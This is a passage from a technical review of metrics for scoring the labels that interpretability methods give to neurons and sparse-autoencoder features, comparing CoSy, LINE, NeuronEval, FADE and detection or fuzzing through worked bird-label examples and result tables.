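The available vocabulary may affect the results too. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the benchmark without the extra class names that Kopf and colleagues had given both methods. For the ResNet50 trained on Places365, INVERT's inverse AUC was 0.84 instead of 0.94, and CLIP-Dissect's was 0.89 instead of 0.92, which reversed their order. INVERT now had only ImageNet classes to describe a network that recognises scenes. The two studies also used different numbers of neurons, so the vocabulary may not explain the whole difference.

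### Narrow labels get full marks

The bird example shows what CoSy's scores miss. As before, the 10,000 images serve as controls, and the generator produces exactly what the label describes. Half of its images for "bird" show birds in flight.

| Label | Inverse AUC, ties count as losses | Inverse AUC, ties count half | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bird in flight" (exact) | 0.99 | 0.995 | 9.95 |
| "gull in flight" (narrow) | 0.99 | 0.995 | 9.95 |
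| "bird" (broad) | 0.495 | 0.745 | 4.92 |

CoSy uses the first version of inverse AUC. Both of its scores penalise the broad label, but neither distinguishes the narrow label from the exact one.

A label that is too narrow, such as "gull" for a neuron that responds to more than gulls, gets a slightly lower score on a labelled dataset. CoSy doesn't penalise it, because it uses the same control images for every label and every generated gull activates the neuron.

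CoSy therefore tests whether a concept is *sufficient* to activate the neuron, not whether the neuron is also active on other things. The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and the fronts of cars could get a nearly perfect score for the label "cat faces", because none of the generated images would show a car.

A search that uses generated images, such as LINE, can favour narrow labels for the same reason. In LINE, a language model proposes a label, SDXL draws five images of it, and the mean activation on these images is the label's score. The language model is given the scores and proposes another label. After ten rounds, it also suggests a more general label based on the best three, and LINE returns the label with the highest score.

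LINE labeled one ResNet neuron "weightlifting" because that label scored higher than the language model's more general one, "table-based exercise". Zaigrajew and colleagues think the general label describes the neuron's broader meaning well. If they are right, selecting by mean activation gave the neuron too narrow a label. But nobody has measured how much of the neuron's activity each label covers, so "weightlifting" might be the better description.

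### Why these scores suit generated images anyway

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng point out that a concept vector made from prompts is incomplete. It contains a 1 for every generated image and a 0 for every control, even if the control shows the concept. In the example, the concept vector for "bird in flight" has a 0 for 100 photographs of flying birds.

These photographs would lower the correct label's score on a metric that passes the missing labels test. With 50 generated images and the 10,000 controls, only 50 of the 150 activating images carry the label, so the label's recall is one third and its correlation is 0.57. If none of the controls had shown a flying bird, the correlation would have been 1, while the half-credit inverse AUC would have risen only from 0.995 to 1.

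Insensitivity to missing labels is therefore an advantage here. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng call it desirable for this kind of data, but they still advise against relying on such metrics alone.

Correlation wouldn't detect a narrow label here either. It also gives "gull in flight" 0.57, since the generated gulls activate the neuron just as the other generated birds do. The data don't contain the information needed to distinguish the two labels, so no formula can distinguish them.

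Inverse AUC also offers less protection for common concepts. Suppose a neuron detects animals, 40% of the controls show animals, and generated and real animals activate it equally strongly. A generated animal then ranks above all the controls without animals but, on average, above only half of those with animals. The correct label "animal" gets an inverse AUC of 0.8, which looks mediocre. If the neuron responds somewhat more strongly to dogs, "dog" scores higher. Removing the animals from the controls would fix this, but it requires knowing which controls show animals.

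### Checking what the label leaves out

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng suggest an F1 score that takes precision from generated images and recall from existing ones. This score would show that the label "gull in flight" is too narrow. Every generated gull activates the neuron, so precision would be 1, but raters would find that the label fits only half of the activating photographs, so recall would be 0.5.

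Raters should see images from the whole range of activations that count as active, because the top 15 might all show gulls even if the neuron also responds to other birds. Precision on generated images can differ from precision on photographs. For example, suppose a neuron responds only to flying birds. If half of the birds in the dataset are flying but the generator produces flying birds 90% of the time, "bird" has a precision of 0.9 instead of 0.5.

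Researchers can instead ignore the prompts and have a model such as SigLIP judge whether the label applies to each image, including the controls. The 100 flying birds among the controls then count as positives for "bird in flight", and half of them count as negatives for "gull in flight". Researchers can then use correlation or AUPRC. The generated images are useful for concepts that are missing from the dataset, though adding them makes the concept look more common than it is. The results also depend on how well the judging model recognises the concept.

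The harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC works only if the controls have labels too. If every control counts as a 0, AUC is 0.67 for both "bird in flight" and "gull in flight", so the harmonic mean can't distinguish between them.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score for sparse-autoencoder features in vision models that needs no generated images. A captioning model describes every patch of an image, and a language model uses these captions and the feature's label to predict the activation on each patch. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. But the test uses five top-activating images and five random ones, and such top-and-random sampling tends to fail to detect labels that are too broad, whereas CoSy fails to detect those that are too narrow.

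### Rankings on generated and natural images

Two studies from 2026 scored the same labels on generated and natural images, and in both studies the ranking of the methods depended on which images were used.

Zaigrajew and colleagues evaluated explanations with CoSy's two scores and with the correlation, on natural images, between a neuron's activations and SigLIP's estimates. They tested 100 neurons in each of six networks. They found a bug in the code of Describe-and-Dissect that affects transformers, so the table averages their results for the four convolutional networks only.

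| Method | Inverse AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 4.52 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 3.58 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.84 | 2.22 | 0.033 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.83 | 2.82 | 0.058 |

Describe-and-Dissect has the lowest inverse AUC but the highest correlation. Its lead in correlation is well within the noise over LINE but exceeds the noise over the other two methods. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute its low CoSy scores to its use of cropped images, which they say leads to overly broad labels such as "various perched creatures". Correlation also penalises narrow labels, which may explain why Describe-and-Dissect does better on it, but the study didn't measure how broad each method's labels were.

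All the correlations are tiny, and those for CLIP-Dissect and INVERT are several times lower than the SigLIP correlations for the same methods in *Beyond Top Activations*. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the correlations themselves.

LINE scores high on CoSy partly because its method resembles the evaluation. It chooses the label with the highest mean activation on SDXL images, which is also the label with the highest MAD when the controls are fixed. CoSy also uses SDXL to generate its evaluation images. When Zaigrajew and colleagues used FLUX instead of SDXL inside LINE, its inverse AUC fell but remained above that of the other methods, and its correlation hardly changed. Some of LINE's advantage on generated images therefore came from using the same generator to choose labels and to evaluate them.

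*Contrastive Semantic Projection* compared methods on 200 units in each of two ResNets and two sparse autoencoders. When all methods chose from the same list of labels, its own method had the highest mean activation on generated images, 41% of each unit's maximum on the probing dataset, against 38% for CLIP-Dissect and 37% for Linear Explanations. On natural images, Linear Explanations had the highest correlation with SigLIP's estimates, 0.276, against 0.242 and 0.237 for the other two methods. The reported standard errors for these correlations are almost 0.04, so the differences are uncertain, but Linear Explanations also had the highest correlation with two larger lists of labels. As in *Beyond Top Activations*, the design of Linear Explanations gives it an advantage on correlation.

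In the same paper, a test on skin-lesion images used only correlation, because no suitable image generator was available. CoSy can't evaluate labels in specialised fields like this unless a generator can depict the concepts.

### Several labels for one neuron

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) applied CoSy's two scores to language models, using generated texts instead of images. To give each neuron several labels, PRISM collects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of the neuron's activations, groups them by meaning into five clusters, and has a language model label each cluster.

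A label's score compares the neuron's activations on texts generated from the label with its activations on control texts. "PRISM (max)" is the highest score among a neuron's five labels, and "PRISM (mean)" is their average score. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL neurons and for two checks. In one check, the five labels came from other neurons. In the other, the language model labelled clusters of random sentences.

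| Labels | Inverse AUC, max | Inverse AUC, mean | MAD, max | MAD, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM's own | 0.85 | 0.65 | 2.98 | 1.24 |
| From random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 | 1.44 | 0.61 |
| From other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 | 1.35 | 0.52 |

The real labels score higher in every column. But the best of five labels from other neurons still has an inverse AUC of 0.65, because the best of five attempts is likely to score fairly high by chance. So 0.65 is a better baseline than 0.5 for comparing PRISM (max) with a method that writes only one label.

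Several labels can describe a neuron that responds to unrelated things, but this doesn't lead to a higher score. If one method labels the InceptionV1 neuron "cat faces" and another gives it the two labels "cat faces" and "car fronts", both get nearly perfect scores, whether one takes the maximum or the mean. To give the second method credit for the cars, one would have to check how many of the activating inputs its labels cover together.

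## Frameworks for comparing explanation scores

CoSy and INVERT both use inverse AUC, but CoSy computes it on generated images and INVERT on a labelled dataset, so the two can give the same label different scores. To keep such choices apart, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng built *NeuronEval*, a framework that treats every score as a function of an activation vector and a concept vector. They describe the evaluations in 19 earlier studies by four parts:

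- the metric, which is the formula that compares the two vectors
- the source of the concept vector, such as dataset labels, raters, a model or prompts
- the granularity, which determines whether the vectors have one entry per pixel, per token or per whole input
- the probing dataset

The table takes eight evaluations apart in this way.

| Evaluation | Metric | Source of the concept vector | Granularity | Probing dataset |
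|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Recall | Raters | Whole image | Separate evaluation images |
| Network Dissection | IoU | Dataset labels | Pixel | Separate evaluation images |
| INVERT | Inverse AUC | Dataset labels | Whole image | Validation images |
| CoSy | Inverse AUC, MAD | Prompts | Whole image | Generated and validation images |
| Linear Explanations | Correlation | Model | Whole image | Validation images |
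| Bills and colleagues | Correlation, top-and-random | Model | Token | Training text |
| Templeton and colleagues | Spearman correlation, top-and-random | Model | Token | Training text |
| Huang and colleagues | F1 | Prompts and a model | Whole text | Generated and training text |

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng found that most studies used only one or two metrics and rarely justified the choice.

### Same metric, different scores

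Two papers can report different scores for the same label, even with the same metric and images, if one computes the metric over whole images and the other over pixels. Suppose a neuron responds to wheels, and in the dataset every wheel belongs to a car and every car has visible wheels. For whole images, the labels "wheel" and "car" both have an IoU of 1, because the neuron is active on exactly the images that show a car. If wheels take up a tenth of each car's pixels and the neuron's active region follows their outline, the pixel-level IoU is still 1 for "wheel" but only 0.1 for "car".

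The probing dataset can also affect an explanation's score. "Bird" has an F1 of 0.67 for the neuron that responds to birds in flight, because half of the birds in the example dataset are perched. On a dataset without perched birds, its F1 would be 1.

The four parts are not fully independent. NeuronEval lists top-and-random correlation as a separate metric, but it is the ordinary correlation formula applied to differently chosen inputs, so it could equally count as a choice of probing dataset. Comparing a correlation from Bills and colleagues with one from Linear Explanations therefore requires checking how each study chose its inputs.

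### What does not fit

Some evaluations have no concept vector of this kind. In many studies, raters judge how well a label fits a whole group of images. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng regard this as a less precise way of asking about each image separately, and so as a minor limitation. That seems mostly right, but a group also lets raters see what the images have in common. For example, they may notice that all the birds are flying, which they couldn't learn from a single image.

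Other studies compare a label with a reference description. For MILAN, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers described each neuron's top images, and the researchers measured how close the automatic label was to these descriptions. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng object that a neuron may have no single correct description, because it responds to several things or to a pattern that is hard to put into words. If the reference for the InceptionV1 neuron were "cat faces", the label "car fronts" would get a low score even though car fronts also activate the neuron. The reference can also be wrong, especially if the people who wrote it saw only the top images.

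NeuronEval doesn't cover a neuron's effect on the network's output, which the paper describes as the framework's most serious gap. The same metrics might still be useful for studying this effect, for example by comparing a unit's activation with the presence of a concept in generated text.

### Combining two scores into one

Once the metric is a separate part, researchers can replace it without changing anything else. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, for example, tried harmonic means. The table shows the scores that six of these metrics give the narrow and broad labels in the bird example, followed by their meta-AUPRC for the ImageNet transformer with broader categories.

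| Metrics combined | "Gull in flight" | "Bird" | Meta-AUPRC, dataset labels | Meta-AUPRC, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC and inverse AUC | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.898 | 0.655 |
| Balanced and inverse balanced accuracy | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.889 | 0.704 |
| Precision and balanced accuracy | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.868 | 0.714 |
| Recall and inverse AUC | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.889 | 0.008 |
| Recall and AUC | 0.60 | 0.998 | 0.708 | 0.613 |
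| Precision and inverse balanced accuracy | 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.861 | 0.647 |

AUC and inverse AUC work well together because each detects the error that the other misses. Recall and AUC both approach 1 for a broad label when the concept is rare, so their mean does too. In the simulated extra labels test, this mean detected the error in every run at activation frequencies of 1% and above, and in none at 0.1% and below. Precision and inverse balanced accuracy fail the missing labels test for a similar reason.

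The first four combinations in the table pass all the simulated tests, but they may not work on real neurons. The combination of precision and balanced accuracy did better on SigLIP's labels than any single metric except AUPRC. In the hidden layer of the ResNet-50, however, removing half of the labels lowered the combination's score for only 64% of neurons.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng call for a more thorough study before anyone relies on these combinations. The known-concept results all come from the output layer of one network, and correlation (0.940) outperformed every combination on its dataset labels.

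### FADE: four scores for one label

Like F1, the other combined scores don't show whether a label is too broad or too narrow. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) instead reports four scores side by side. It evaluates labels for neurons and sparse-autoencoder features in language models, using a second language model as the judge.

*Clarity* measures whether texts written from the label activate the feature. The judge writes the texts, and sentences from a large text collection serve as controls. The statistic is a rescaled inverse AUC:

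clarity = |2 · inverse AUC − 1|

Clarity is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Like CoSy's scores, it falls when a label is too broad but not when the label is too narrow.

*Responsiveness* uses the same statistic on 500 existing sentences, 50 from the highest activations and 450 from four lower ranges. The judge rates how clearly each sentence expresses the label, as 0 (not at all), 1 (partly) or 2 (clearly). Puri and colleagues discard the 1s and calculate how well the activations separate the 2s from the 0s.

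*Purity* uses the same ratings but a different statistic, average precision. It treats the ratings as ground truth and ranks the sentences by activation, which this report calls inverse AUPRC. It falls if many strongly activating sentences don't fit the label, which happens when a feature responds to several unrelated things and the label names only one.

*Faithfulness* measures the effect on the output. Puri and colleagues multiply a neuron's activation by factors between −50 and 50, or set a sparse-autoencoder feature to multiples of its highest activation. The model then continues 50 sentences for 30 tokens each, and the judge rates whether the continuations express the label. If *R₀* is the share that do when the activation is zero, and *R* is the highest share at any factor, then

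faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or 0 if this is negative

For example, an increase from 10% to 55% of the continuations gives a faithfulness of 0.5. This score can't show whether a label is too broad or too narrow for the inputs that activate the feature. It also doesn't detect features that suppress a concept.

### Two problems with clarity

The absolute value in the clarity formula lets neurons score well if their activation falls when the concept is present, but it also raises the scores of wrong labels. In CoSy's test, random labels for output neurons had inverse AUCs near 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. If the inverse AUCs of random labels for language-model neurons vary as much, the labels' average clarity would be about 0.35 instead of 0. Sparse-autoencoder features would have a lower baseline because they are inactive on most texts of any kind, so most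 pairs of texts tie.

This may affect one of Puri and colleagues' comparisons. They found an average clarity of 0.67 for neurons in Gemma-2-2B and 0.57 for sparse-autoencoder features in the same layer, and concluded that precise labels are harder to write for the features. Their other evidence includes a group of features with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. Scoring random labels for both kinds of unit would show how much of the difference in clarity comes from the baseline.

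A second problem is that the printed formula counts ties as zero, so a label whose texts never activate a sparse feature would have an inverse AUC of 0 and a clarity of 1. Puri and colleagues report low clarity for many such features, which suggests that their code handles ties differently.

### Detection and fuzzing

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2025) uses a test called *detection*, which takes less compute. A language model reads a label and several texts, then classifies each text as fitting the label or not. EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, describes using activating texts from the deciles of a feature's activations and twenty random texts that don't activate it. Detection therefore also tests weaker activations, which ratings of top examples leave out.

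Fuzzing tests a label against marked tokens instead of whole texts, so in NeuronEval's terms it differs from detection in granularity. In the instructions used by Paulo and colleagues, a text counts as correct only if every marked token fits the label. In one of their examples, the label is about tight ends, a position in American football, and the marked words are "about" and "men" in a text about football coaches. A label such as "American football" might do well on detection for a feature that responds only to names of positions, because those names mostly occur in texts about football. Fuzzing could show that the label doesn't identify the right words.

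Papers can report the same detection statistic under different names. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses balanced accuracy, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses AUC. The two are equal for yes-or-no answers.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* objects that yes-or-no tests can't evaluate a label if the sample contains no activating input. This is a good argument against small uniform samples, but it doesn't apply to EleutherAI's procedure, which always includes activating texts.

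### Which errors each score detects

To compare the scores, suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on sentences about birds in flight and 0 on all others. These sentences are rare, so FADE's sample contains 50 activating sentences and 450 others. Four labels then behave as follows:

- "Bird in flight" is exactly right.
- "Gull in flight" fits half of the activating sentences and no others.
- "Bird" fits all the activating sentences. Sentences about perched birds are so rare that the samples contain none, but half of the texts that the judge writes from this label are about perched birds.
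- "Animal" fits all the activating sentences and 10% of the others. Only 5% of the texts written from it activate the feature.

With ties counting half, the scores are approximately:

| Label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bird in flight" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Gull in flight" | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| "Bird" | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Animal" | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

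Only clarity detects that "bird" is too broad. The other three depend on a small sample of non-activating sentences, so they have the same weakness as top-and-random sampling. Similarly, in one of Puri and colleagues' real examples, a feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labelled "belt". The label scores high on responsiveness and purity but low on clarity, because texts written about belts rarely contain the expression.

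A label that is too narrow or far too broad can have low purity. Clarity helps to distinguish the two cases because it is high for the narrow label "gull in flight" and very low for the broad label "animal". Responsiveness adds the least here, since it hardly changes for the narrow label and does not detect the moderately broad one.

These scores also depend on which model rates the sentences. Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and compared its ratings with those of the larger GPT-4o. Their ratings matched on 93% of the sentences that GPT-4o rated 0 and on 79% of those it rated 2. But GPT-4o rated twelve times as many sentences 0 as 2, so the disagreements among the 0s (about 16,000 sentences) slightly outnumber the sentences both models rated 2. GPT-4o mini may have rated most of these 16,000 sentences 1, and FADE discards sentences with that rating. But if it rated a quarter of them 2,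 that quarter would make up about a fifth of the sentences counted as fitting the label.

### What the four scores show in practice

Puri and colleagues compared four ways of writing labels for features in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. One used words that were unusually frequent in the texts that most activated the feature. Another listed the ten words that the feature makes most probable in the output, without using the texts.

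| Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues' own, written from top texts | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Frequent words in top texts | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Words made more probable | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The output-based labels have the highest faithfulness but the lowest clarity and responsiveness. We would expect this if a feature's causes and effects need different descriptions, and averaging the scores together would hide it. The faithfulness figures are less certain than the others because Puri and colleagues ran that test only on features with a clarity and responsiveness of at least 0.5, so the average for each set of labels may cover different features.

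Puri and colleagues also examined Choi and colleagues' labels for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These labels came from a model fine-tuned for a high simulation score, which is the correlation between predicted and real activations. The top 10% of labels by simulation score had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and lower purity. Puri and colleagues' own labels had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. However, they had used FADE to help refine their prompts, which gives their labels an advantage on its scores.

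### Both sets of scores in one study

Boggust and colleagues used detection, fuzzing and FADE's four scores to check whether labels in a structured language are as accurate as ordinary sentences. Their language has separate symbols for an exact word, a word in all its forms and a category such as colours, and can restrict each to a context such as politics. They tested 100 features per layer in three sparse autoencoders, one for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma-2-2B.

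They conclude that the structured labels are as accurate as natural language, but only some of the results support this. A non-inferiority test checks whether one method is worse than another by more than a set margin. The structured labels passed on clarity for all three autoencoders, on detection only for GPT-2, and on responsiveness only for the larger Gemma autoencoder. Not passing doesn't prove that the labels are worse, but it leaves the claim of equal accuracy unsettled in those cases.

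Boggust and colleagues note that slightly narrow labels can do well on clarity, while slightly broad ones can do well on detection, fuzzing, responsiveness and purity. Structured labels that are a little too narrow would therefore produce the consistent results on clarity and the mixed results on the other scores. The study didn't measure how broad the labels were, so this is only one possible explanation. The labels from the two natural-language methods also differ. The structured labels scored significantly higher than those from one of them on clarity in all three autoencoders, and on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness in two.

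### One score or several

Research on language models has mostly relied on simulation. In their 2025 survey, Feldhus and Kopf list ten studies that correlate predicted with real activations, three that steer the model's output, two that use AUC, two that use mean activation difference, and one each for detection with fuzzing, purity with responsiveness, and F1. They warn that a high simulation score may reflect the predicting model's skill at recognising patterns rather than the quality of the label. Shuffling the labels, as Chen did, can test for this.

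A program that has to choose among thousands of labels needs a single score. Correlation or F1 can work if the inputs represent the whole dataset, because either kind of error lowers both scores. A researcher who wants to improve a label needs more detail. For example, low purity shows that "gull in flight" needs to be wider, while low clarity shows that "bird" needs to be narrower.

Reporting more scores doesn't help if they share a weakness. In the example above, "bird" gets full marks on detection, responsiveness and purity, and only its clarity score shows the error. Someone who averaged the four scores, or counted how many were higher for each label, would prefer "bird" (0.88 on average) to "gull in flight" (0.80), although both labels are wrong. A profile with one score for each kind of error would avoid this. The score for effects on the output can remain separate because it measures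 something different.
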